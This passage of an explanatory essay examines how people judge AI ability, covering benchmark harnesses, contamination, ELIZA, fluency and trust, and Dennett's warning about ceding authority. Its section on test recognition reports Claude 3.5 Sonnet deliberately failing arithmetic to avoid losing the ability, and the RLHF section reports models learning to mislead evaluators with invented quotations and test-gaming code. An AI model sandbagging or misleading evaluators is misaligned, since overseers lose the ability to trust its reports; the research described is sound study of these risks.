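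For current systems, the obstacle is often in the software around the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that acts on a user's behalf as a language model plus a *harness*, the code that controls how the system calls the model. The harness assembles each prompt, passes on the results of the model's actions, runs tools such as a web browser, and keeps track of what has happened so far. Without a harness, a model can only turn one piece of text into another.

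ARC-AGI-3 showed how much a harness can matter. The benchmark consists of simple-looking games without instructions, so a player has to explore, guess the goal and work out the rules. People can solve all of them. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people need, so 50% does not mean the system solved half the games.

In July 2026, OpenAI's engineers investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at these games. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. OpenAI built a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised old material, and the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI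 was reporting on its own product, but ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, soon found a larger effect.

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on games that are not public, using two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, as OpenAI recommends. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for different amounts of reasoning:

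| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize's summary gives 62.7% and 99.9%, the best results from each harness, but these come from different reasoning settings. When both harnesses are compared at maximum effort, the gap is still 36 points.

The 62.7% figure shows how Astra compares with other companies' models when all of them have the same minimal setup. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The 99.9% figure shows what Astra can do in these games with the memory features its developer built for it, so it is the better guide for someone who will use the model with those features. It is arguably also the fairer comparison with people, since the human players could remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

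Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

### What current systems can do

The ARC-AGI-3 result is hard to dismiss as only the appearance of ability. Astra, using the Provider Adapter harness, had to learn the games as it played, and it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize notes that the games are tightly bounded, with fixed rules and definite goals, and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

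Another checked result comes from FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems maintained by the research group Epoch AI. Tier 4 is its hardest part. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, or 42 of its 43 problems. Tier 4 originally had 50 problems, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 corrections and 7 removals in June 2026. Mistakes in a benchmark can also hide ability, because a correct answer may be marked wrong.

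OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, with their solutions, which is an obvious reason for suspicion. Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro, solved 55% of the withheld problems and 25% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but it gives no sign of cheating. Cheating is an even less likely explanation for Astra's score, because Astra missed only one problem in 43 and so must have solved nearly all the withheld ones too.

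The same model does far worse on unsolved mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 problems from Paul Erdős's list that were still open in August 2026, so a system could not recall a published solution. It had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two of the 68 (3%). That is remarkable by human standards, but someone who relied on Astra to settle such a problem would nearly always be disappointed.

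The claim that a system "merely seems intelligent" is about a particular system and task, and a suitable test can refute it. The claim is false of GPT-6 Astra on Tier 4 problems, but it was true of GPT-4o when the model explained rhyme schemes that it could not follow. Applied to language models in general, the claim is too vague to predict what any of them will get wrong.

### When a score stops measuring the ability

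A benchmark can lose its value even if its questions stay the same. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from public software projects. A model has to change the code, and automatic tests check whether the change works. From August 2024, AI companies used it widely to show how well their models could program. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had released the benchmark, recommended abandoning it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

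OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reports that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That makes about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, on which a good programmer could submit a correct solution and still fail. Many of the problems and solutions were also in training data. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory.

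The two faults make each other worse. If a test accepts the original fix but rejects other correct ones, a model that has memorized the original has an advantage over one that solves the problem itself. A rising score could then reflect better programming or better recall, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone. A published solution in the training data gives the model an answer it was supposed to work out, just as Hans's questioner did for Hans.

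The Decoder suggests that OpenAI may have had a commercial motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals' models look better. But OpenAI's evidence also counted against its own GPT-5.2, and other researchers can check whether a model reproduces a memorized fix. OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the best models' scores on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A rise that fast may be real progress, but it needed checking after the problems with SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI has since examined SWE-Bench Pro as well.

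### Other standards

Long before these benchmarks, critics of the Turing test had proposed alternatives to conversation alone. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's Total Turing Test requires a robot to be indistinguishable from a person in everything people can do, including seeing, moving about and handling objects. Harnad thought that words get their meaning partly from this kind of contact with things, so passing would be better evidence of a mind than conversation alone. But the test still measures resemblance to people. A system that diagnosed illnesses superbly would fail if it could not handle objects, and one that passed would presumably have human weaknesses as well as human skills. Harnad also accepted that passing would not prove that the robot had a mind.

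Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, proposed a test in which the machine neither converses nor pretends to be human, so a charming manner cannot help it. The test uses pairs of sentences named after Terry Winograd, who had devised an early example. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the word "it" means the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so Levesque expected that a machine would need common sense to choose the right meaning.

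At a 2016 contest based on the Winograd test, the best program got 58% right, not far above guessing. By 2019, language models were getting about 90%. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reached that level by taking a model trained on a large amount of ordinary text and training it further on tens of thousands of sentences like those in the test. Much like chess, the test failed as a sign of general intelligence because a machine could acquire the skill without most of what people had assumed it required. Two of the test's early advocates, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, later helped write its history, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

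Novel puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI-3 are meant to prevent this by measuring how well a system learns something unfamiliar. But a puzzle stays novel only for a while, and developers can train on similar ones. Researchers can also check for recall by slightly altering a familiar puzzle so that the famous answer is wrong. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven leading models of the time this way, and all of them sometimes gave the remembered reasoning for the original puzzle. Astra's later success with unfamiliar games shows that such failures are not permanent in language models, but it does not show how Astra would do on the altered puzzles.

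Tests based on long tasks come closest to ordinary work. METR times skilled people on software and research tasks, then gives the same tasks to a model to estimate the length of task it completes half the time. A model that can complete a task that takes an expert several hours can presumably keep track of a plan and recover from its mistakes, which a short question cannot show. However, if a model has an even chance of completing each of ten independent tasks, it has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing all ten. The tasks also have clear goals and results that are easy to score, unlike much office work. Once models can do nearly all of them, testers have to find longer ones and pay experts to spend days on each.

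None of these standards determines whether a system is intelligent, but the last two are closer to what a user needs to know. Users who know which tasks a system completed, under what conditions and how often, can compare those tasks with the one they need done. The comparison still assumes that the system will behave in use as it did in the test.

### Models that recognise a test

That assumption is safe for a thermometer and was probably safe for Deep Blue, but it is less safe for a language model, which can often tell a test from ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would give the test the higher rating about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the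 human group.

In an experiment that Apollo Research published in 2024, some models went beyond recognising a test and changed their behaviour in it. The researchers gave models an arithmetic test and a document they could read. One version of the document contained a warning that a score above 50% would lead the developers to remove the model's arithmetic ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% of the questions right when it had a reason to do well, and 34% when it had this reason to do badly. The model got sums wrong on purpose to seem worse at arithmetic, whereas Turing had imagined a machine doing so to pass for a person.

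The warning was artificial, and most tests give a model no such reason to fail. Models may more often have the opposite problem and be more careful in a test than in use, because the test resembles those used in their training. More questions of the same kind would not help in either case, just as more demonstrations did not help with Hans. Testers can make the test harder to recognise, for example by building it from real requests, and compare its results with records of what the model does in ordinary work.

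## Why people read ability into humanlike output

Most people who use a chatbot form an opinion of it from its replies, much as they would with a person, and never test it systematically. People were already doing this with ELIZA, usually described as the first chatbot. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote it at MIT between 1964 and 1966, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. ELIZA follows so few rules that it is easy to see how little is involved in producing its replies.

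### How ELIZA produced a reply

Weizenbaum (1966) explained that ELIZA mostly rearranges the user's own words. A separate file, the script, lists keywords, each with rules for splitting a sentence into parts (decomposition) and building a reply from those parts (reassembly). The longest list he had tried contained about 50 keywords.

One of his examples is the sentence "It seems that you hate me", which ELIZA handles as follows:

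1. The program looks up each word in its list and finds the keyword "you".
2. It tries the decomposition rules for that keyword. The rule (0 YOU 0 ME), in which each 0 stands for any number of words, fits the sentence and splits it into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".
3. The matching reassembly rule is (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU). The program prints these words, but puts the third part of the sentence where the 3 is.
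4. The reply is "What makes you think I hate you".

The rules do not use the meaning of "hate". If the user had typed "It seems that you photocopy me", the same rules would have produced "What makes you think I photocopy you". Weizenbaum compares the program to a foreigner who catches only the words "you" and "me" but wants to appear interested.

A few refinements make ELIZA's replies more lifelike. The program ranks keywords, so in "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" takes priority over "I", and ELIZA prints a question about who in particular the user is thinking of. When a sentence contains no keyword, the program prints an empty remark or reuses something the user typed earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user types only "Bullies", and ELIZA responds with a question about whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. The program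 had only stored an earlier sentence and changed "my" to "your" and "me" to "you", but the reply looks like a therapist's insight.

Weizenbaum's best-known script for ELIZA imitates a psychotherapist, because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum stressed that this assumption comes from the patient. In the same way, ELIZA's users supplied the knowledge and reasoning they thought they saw in its replies.

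### The ELIZA effect

The tendency to credit a program with understanding because its words resemble a person's is called the ELIZA effect. *Weizenbaum's Secretary* quotes Weizenbaum's most famous example. His secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine. She asked to try it, and after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum wrote that he had not realised such brief use of a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

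The secretary's request is weak evidence of a delusion, since people also want privacy when they write a diary. Other reactions were clearer mistakes about what ELIZA could do. A University of St Andrews lecture, *Joseph Weizenbaum*, lists several that shocked Weizenbaum. Therapists suggested using such programs for automated therapy, and some people believed ELIZA had solved the problem of understanding ordinary language. These anecdotes do not show how common such beliefs were.

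The ELIZA effect does not depend on deception. ELIZA seldom passes for human in modern Turing tests, and Weizenbaum's secretary knew she was typing to a program. Telling people that they are talking to a machine may therefore not stop them from overestimating it.

In 1966 Weizenbaum hoped that people would stop thinking of a program as intelligent once they understood how it worked and "its magic crumbles away". That hope is reasonable for a program with 50 keywords, but nobody can explain a particular reply from a large language model in the same way. By 1976 he had turned to the question of how artificial intelligence should be used. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* objects to using it for some purposes but does not deny that it is possible.

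### What fluency is worth as evidence

People who judge a machine's ability by its fluency use a rule that works fairly well for judging other people. Someone who knows a subject can usually talk about it easily, and someone who doesn't will often hesitate, contradict themselves or run out of things to say.

Suppose, for illustration, that 200 people answer a question about tax law, and half of them know the subject. If 90% of those who know it answer fluently and 30% of the others do, there will be 90 fluent answers from people who know the subject and 30 from people who don't. A fluent answer therefore raises the chance that the speaker knows the subject from 50% to 75%.

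Now suppose that 200 language models get the same question. Half of them are again able, and 98% of the able models and 95% of the others answer fluently. Able models then give 98 of the fluent answers and the others give 95, so a model that answers fluently has only a 51% chance of being able. Anyone who applied the human figures to models would be 75% confident that such a model was able, when the correct figure is 51%.

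The listener also loses stumbling as a warning sign. In the example, 80 of the 200 people stumble, and 70 of those 80 don't know the subject. Only 7 of the 200 models stumble, and most models that lack the knowledge give no sign of it in how they write.

A fluent model can still be likely to be right. If 90% of models can do a task, a user who reads a fluent answer from one of them should be about 90% confident that it can do the task too. But that confidence would rest almost entirely on the models' record, which the user has to learn from somewhere other than the prose. Fluency is also good evidence that a model can write, which is most of what some tasks require.

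### Style without the knowledge

Researchers can test this by changing a model's style while keeping its knowledge roughly the same. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) did so in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training smaller, openly available models on ChatGPT's answers. Some developers at the time were claiming that this cheap method produced models nearly as good as ChatGPT.

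The training transferred style very well. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, Meta's LLaMA model originally did the same 13% of the time. After the most training, it did so 81% of the time, almost as often as a second answer from ChatGPT did (83%). The share of LLaMA's answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

About 70 crowd workers then compared answers to 255 requests without knowing which model had written them. They rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the larger LLaMA model's score fell from 20 to 15 after the training, while ChatGPT scored 31. In one example, the imitator explained a machine-learning method in the same format as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the explanation was completely wrong.

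The raters were partly right. The original models often failed to do what the user asked, and the training largely fixed that. But the raters tended to miss factual errors, which they would have needed expertise or more time to detect. GPT-4 showed much the same preferences when the researchers used it as a judge, so replacing human raters with a model did not remove the problem.

Copying can also transfer some knowledge. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the same LLaMA model on ChatGPT's answers to questions resembling the factual test, its score rose from 20 to 27. They thought a far larger and more varied collection of answers might close more of the gap, so their result applies to the models and modest amounts of data developers used in 2023. It still shows that people can rate two systems as about equal when one is much less accurate on factual questions.

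### Longer explanations

Users often judge a model's answer with nothing to compare it to. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones by reading its explanations. Across the two main experiments, 301 participants in the United States each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers selected questions on which the models' certainty varied widely, and the models got between 50% and 63% of them right.

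When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, they generally overestimated how reliable the answers were. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would rate the right one higher about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

The models had better information than their explanations conveyed. A model assigns a probability to the answer it chooses, but users don't normally see that probability. These probabilities would have ranked the right answer higher about 75% to 78% of the time.

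In the next experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version, about nine words long, contained only the answer and a statement such as "I am not sure". Participants trusted short explanations more than bare statements, and long explanations most of all. But the longer text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They ranked the answers correctly 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, a difference that could easily be chance.

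The reason is probably the same as in the tax example. A person who can write 115 relevant words about why two colliding carts end up with the same velocity probably knows some physics. A language model can write as much in support of any of the four possible answers, so the length is very weak evidence that it knows physics.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why the explanations sound surer than the models' probabilities warrant. After giving an answer, a model may continue with whatever text best fits that answer. Training models on human preferences may also contribute, because people prefer long, detailed explanations.

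### Training for approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The developers then adjust the original model so that its answers score higher. If the raters can't tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct, the training rewards both.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and gave them the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program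 worked, and could run it on their own tests.

The researchers trained the models in three ways. For the reading task, they used one reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, which was roughly how the students checked programs. The table shows how often people accepted a wrong answer as correct.

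| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy hardly improved. The evaluators had not become careless either. The readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and ran slightly more tests.

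Before training, a model arguing for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. Programs written after training were harder to read and better at passing simple tests. One of them passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

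In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that much of this effect came from faults in the experiment. They examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never saw the passage, so these models could judge only how plausible an argument sounded. The code also cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, the model being trained could not have worked out the answers to about 86–88% of the questions. It therefore had little opportunity to become more accurate, though it could still become more persuasive.

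Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, using a newer model, giving it the whole passage and having it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the newer model or the added reasoning also made some difference. They re-ran only one of the three versions and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They still accept that training on users' feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products.

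Given this criticism, the original experiment is weak evidence about how often ordinary training makes models misleading. It is better evidence about what convinces people, because the evaluators did accept more wrong answers from the trained models. The reading results also depend on the evaluators having only three minutes. A typical passage was about 5,000 tokens, which would take roughly fifteen minutes to read, so nobody could check an argument against all of it. Many people who ask a chatbot about a long document are in a similar position.

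### From one answer to the next

Someone who has checked one answer and found it correct still has to guess what else the system can do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people make that guess. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

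People's estimates did not change for most randomly chosen pairs of questions. When they did change, a program could predict this reasonably well from the text of the questions. People seemed to expect related skills to go together, as they usually do in humans, but in language models they often did not. Llama-2 70B, for example, calculated an economic quantity correctly but got a basic arithmetic problem wrong. It also kept track of players changing positions in one football puzzle but failed at an almost identical one.

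These expectations can make a more capable model worse to use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. As an illustration, suppose a user has 100 questions of each type. The user soon sees the first model's limits and gives it only the arithmetic, so all 100 answers are right. The second model seems good at mathematics generally, so the user asks it all 300 questions and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the user is better off with the weaker model.

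The researchers then scored how well people's expectations matched the results of eight real models. The score depends on how cautious the user is. If a user will use a model when they are at least 50% sure of a correct answer, one wrong answer counts as much as one missed right answer. If they insist on being 99% sure, one wrong answer counts as much as 99 missed right answers.

GPT-4 had the best score at the 50% level, 0.569 out of 1, compared with 0.466 for Alpaca, a much smaller model. At the 99% level, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, and Alpaca had the best, 0.392, but that difference is very small. The researchers also estimated people's expectations with a program trained on the survey, and used a sample of only 500 question pairs. The reversal is therefore less certain than the reasoning behind it, which applies to any model that makes mistakes where people don't expect them.

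All eight models are old, and newer ones may match people's expectations better. In HEARSAYBENCH, the strongest model had a much smaller gap between two related skills than the average model, but that test did not measure people's expectations.

### When people expect too little

People can also underrate a model because it fails at something they find easy. Vafa and colleagues predicted from their survey that a wrong answer had a 46% chance of changing someone's estimate, and a right answer 32%. Their examples suggest that people who see a model fail an easy question expect it to fail harder ones too. That expectation is sensible for a person, but a model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" may still be good at mathematics.

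In the Finnish imitation game, judges who took colloquial language as a sign of a human author were nearly always wrong, because they underestimated how well the model could write everyday Finnish. They judged by style, as did the people who were impressed by long explanations, but those people overestimated the machine.

Hesitant wording can also mislead people. Steyvers and colleagues added "I am not sure" explanations to answers regardless of whether they were right, and participants trusted those answers less, including the correct ones.

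The same experiment suggests a way to correct both kinds of mistake. The researchers looked only at cases in which the wording matched the model's hidden probability, so that hesitant explanations went with doubtful answers and confident ones with likely answers. In those cases, participants' estimates were closer to the truth, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers calculated this from existing responses and did not test a redesigned chatbot, but the result shows that people can use accurate signals of uncertainty.

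Experience can also correct first impressions if users find out whether the answers were right. Suppose a user thinks a model is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or 60% of the time on the questions she asks at work. She checks ten answers and finds that six are correct. That result is about 22 times as likely if the true rate is 60%, so she should now be about 96% sure of the lower figure. If nine or ten had been correct, she would have had good reason to trust the model more.

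Vafa and colleagues expect people's judgements to change as they get to know language models, and recommend repeating the survey over time. Their participants saw only one earlier answer before each judgement, so the results describe first impressions better than the views of regular users. But regular users learn little about a model if they rarely discover its mistakes. They may also come to trust it too much if they check its answers to easy questions and then rely on it for hard ones.

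## The argument that authority will pass to systems that only seem competent

Misjudging one answer from a chatbot usually does limited harm, but the harm could be much greater if people made the same mistake when choosing who makes decisions in medicine, law or government. In *The Singularity*, a short essay answering the website Edge's question about machines that think, Dennett (2015) argued that this was the real danger from AI.

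### Dennett's essay

The singularity is the supposed moment when AI surpasses its makers in intelligence and takes over. Dennett compares it to an urban legend, with just enough scientific plausibility to support a frightening punch line. He thinks the alarm distracts people from a nearer problem that needs no further breakthroughs, which is that they are about to give up control of their affairs to "artificial agents that can't think".

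The process is insidious, he says, because each step makes "good local sense". Doing large sums on paper is foolish when a calculator is faster and almost perfectly reliable. There is little point in memorising train timetables that a phone can display, and a satellite navigation system keeps track of a driver's position better than the driver does. At a much more advanced stage of the same process, doctors increasingly depend on diagnostic systems.

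Dennett sees nothing wrong with leaving the drudgery of thought to machines, as long as people do not delude themselves about what the machines are and do not let their own mental skills waste away.

He traces the delusion partly to the public forgetting a distinction that early researchers made between artificial intelligence and cognitive simulation. Artificial intelligence was engineering meant to get a job done by any method that worked, while cognitive simulation was the modelling of human thought, in which humanlike errors counted as a success. The public now takes AI to mean passing the Turing test, he says. People therefore imagine that any machine behind an impressive result must be an agent much like a human, and they are tempted to ask more of it than its designers intended.

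The essay ends with a warning about "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". In another copy, Edge's *The Singularity*, the machines are "basically clueless in almost all regards", which means they may still be excellent in one. Philosophy Break quotes a third version, in which the danger is that people will "over-estimate the comprehension of our latest thinking tools".

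### The argument in steps

Dennett does not number his premises, but his argument is roughly this:

1. People judge a system's ability partly by how much it resembles an able person.
2. They hand decisions over to it accordingly.
3. Each handover is sensible by itself, and is hard to reverse because people lose skills they no longer use.
4. The system falls short in some of the cases that matter.
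5. Therefore authority passes to the system beyond its competence.

People cede authority to a system when they let its output settle a decision without a check that could overturn it. This is not always a mistake, since most people do it whenever they use a calculator. It becomes a mistake when the system settles decisions it isn't competent to make.

Dennett's everyday examples do not illustrate the first premise. Nobody trusts a calculator because it resembles a mathematician, or a navigation system because it resembles a taxi driver. But nobody can ask a calculator for legal advice, whereas a chatbot answers questions about contracts as readily as questions about recipes, so its users have to work out for themselves where its competence ends. Without a record of its results, they have little to go on except how it sounds. The ELIZA effect and the experiments with long explanations suggest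 that many people do judge a machine by how it sounds, although people sometimes also expect too little of one.

Systems can also gain authority without resembling people. Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, complained that policy makers had "abdicated" their responsibility to technology they did not understand. His examples included the systems used to select targets in Vietnam, which had no humanlike manner. He thought most of the harm computers might do would come from the properties people attributed to them. He also thought laypeople got their ideas about computers from the computer profession's own publicity, amplified by the press. A reputation can therefore have the same effect as a humanlike manner, and the first premise is more plausible if it covers both.

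The second premise, that people delegate according to their opinion of a system, leaves out other motives. A hospital may insist on a trial even if a system impresses everyone, or buy an unimpressive one because it is cheap. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect competition to push firms into delegating, because those that keep strict human oversight will be slower than rivals that do not. They describe systems that make better decisions than people, but a firm under the same pressure might also knowingly accept slightly worse decisions at a much lower price.

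Legal liability is another motive for deferring to machines. Dennett remarks that a doctor who defies a proven diagnostic system "will be asking for a malpractice suit". If she overrules the system and is wrong, she has to defend her own judgment, but if she follows it and it is wrong, she can point to its record. A hospital can therefore formally allow its doctors to overrule the system while giving them good reasons never to do so.

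### Sensible steps that are hard to reverse

Dennett supports the claim about skills with the saying "use it or lose it" and gives no data. The philosopher Alva Noë develops the worry in NHPR's *Is The Concern Artificial Intelligence — Or Autonomy?* He notes that even car mechanics now rely on diagnostic computers, and wonders whether anyone will know how to drive once cars drive themselves. If the electricity grid failed, he says, people would be back in the 19th century without their ancestors' know-how. But he adds that humans have always depended on technology, so a large enough breakdown would have forced a radical reorganisation in any period.

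People can depend on a machine without giving it authority. Dennett's example of dependence is the Internet. He thought that panic after it crashed could destroy society within days, but people who need the Internet to send messages still decide what the messages say. Losing a skill increases a machine's authority mainly when that skill is the only way to check the machine. Someone who has forgotten long division can check one calculator against another. A doctor who can no longer read scans could also consult a second machine, but two machines trained on similar scans may well make the same mistakes.

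The loss of skill can start before the machine is competent. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". If students expect machines to read medical scans in ten years, fewer of them will train to do it. Hospitals will then be short of people who can, and will have to adopt the machines sooner, with fewer experts left to check them.

Weizenbaum described how people can become stuck with a system even if no one forgets anything. Teams of programmers spend years building a very large system, and most of them have left by the time it is used. No person or small team then understands how the whole system works, so any substantial change may break it. The people who depend on it cannot correct it or do without it.

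These mechanisms are plausible but not inevitable. An organisation can preserve a skill by making people practise it, if it is willing to pay them for work a machine could do faster. Managers under competitive pressure will be tempted to cut this cost, especially if the machine has not made a serious mistake for some time.

### Better on average

Dennett makes a large concession about the fourth premise. He says that if Watson, IBM's question-answering system, turns out to be better than human experts at generating diagnoses from the available data, using its results will be "morally obligatory", whether or not Watson can think. His argument therefore gives no reason to withhold authority from a system that really is better. Dennett also says that doctors already depend on systems that are provably more reliable than any human diagnostician, but he names no study that proves it.

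He also does not say what "better" means, and the definition matters. Suppose a clinic has 950 routine cases and 50 rare, grave ones. A machine is right in 99% of the routine cases but only 60% of the grave ones, while a person is right in 97% of both.

| | Machine's errors | Person's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 950 routine cases | 9.5 | 28.5 |
| 50 rare and grave cases | 20 | 1.5 |
| All 1,000 cases | 29.5 | 30 |

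On average, the machine makes half an error fewer than the person. A doctor who went against its answer might indeed have trouble in court if judged on the figures for all cases. But among the patients who most need a correct answer, the machine gets 20 wrong and the person gets one or two wrong.

Suppose one grave error does as much harm as *w* routine ones. The machine's total harm is then 9.5 + 20*w*, and the person's is 28.5 + 1.5*w*. The two are equal when *w* is about 1.03, so the person does less harm if a grave error is even 4% worse than a routine one. If *w* is 10, the machine does nearly five times as much harm as the person (209.5 against 43.5).

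The average also depends on the mix of cases. In a hospital where 100 of the 1,000 cases are grave, the same machine would make 49 errors and the person would still make 30. A manager who relied on the clinic's average would expect far fewer errors from the machine.

Someone who tried the machine out would probably miss the problem. A random sample of 20 cases has a 36% chance of containing no grave cases and a 55% chance of containing no errors by the machine. A human doctor who handled 20 routine cases perfectly would probably be good at grave ones too, but observers who expect the same of the machine will overrate it in the cases that matter most.

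The clinic would do best to give the routine cases to the machine and the grave ones to the person, which cuts the expected number of errors from about 30 to 11. This works only if somebody can tell which cases are grave before diagnosis. If ten of the 50 grave cases go to the machine by mistake, the expected number of errors rises to 14.7, still much better than either could do alone. But if the machine does the sorting, it may miss the same unusual cases that it would later misdiagnose.

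Dividing the work also puts the person's skill at risk, because she now sees 50 cases instead of 1,000. If her accuracy in grave cases dropped from 97% to 80%, she would make 10 errors in them, far more than before but half as many as the machine makes.

Giving the machine every case makes the comparison more misleading over time. Suppose doctors who have stopped practising would now be right in only 95% of cases of each kind. They would make 50 errors to the machine's 29.5, so a new comparison of averages would clearly favour the machine, although it had not improved. Anyone who saw only the totals would think a return to human doctors was a step backwards, even though the doctors would still make only 2.5 errors in grave cases.

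None of this counts against a machine that is better at both kinds of case. If the machine were right in 98% of the grave cases, it would make one error in those cases and 10.5 altogether, and Dennett's concession would apply in full. Defenders of human judgement sometimes assume that some grave cases must be beyond any machine, but they need to show this for the machine in question.

### Would a perfect machine remove the worry?

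A machine that made no errors in any of the 1,000 cases would mostly satisfy Dennett, though he would still worry about what happens if it shuts down. Several arguments that sound like his would be harder to answer.

Weizenbaum held that people should not delegate some decisions even to a capable machine. In the central passage of *Computer Power and Human Reason*, quoted in *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024), he grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may sometimes even get them right, but says they would reach them "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He concludes that since nobody knows how to make computers wise, nobody should now give them "tasks that demand wisdom".

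The computer scientist John McCarthy read Weizenbaum's book as claiming that computers could never reason as powerfully as humans. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) denied this and repeated that he saw no way to bound the intelligence a computer might in principle attain. He argued that a computer's intelligence would always be alien to some human affairs, because a computer could not learn about the world by growing up in it as a person does.

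McCarthy and Weizenbaum disagreed most clearly about psychotherapy. McCarthy could not see what was wrong with a computer therapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that the harm it does has to be considered. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to think of themselves as objects. Researchers could test this prediction. If patients got better and felt no less human afterwards, this objection would be much weaker.

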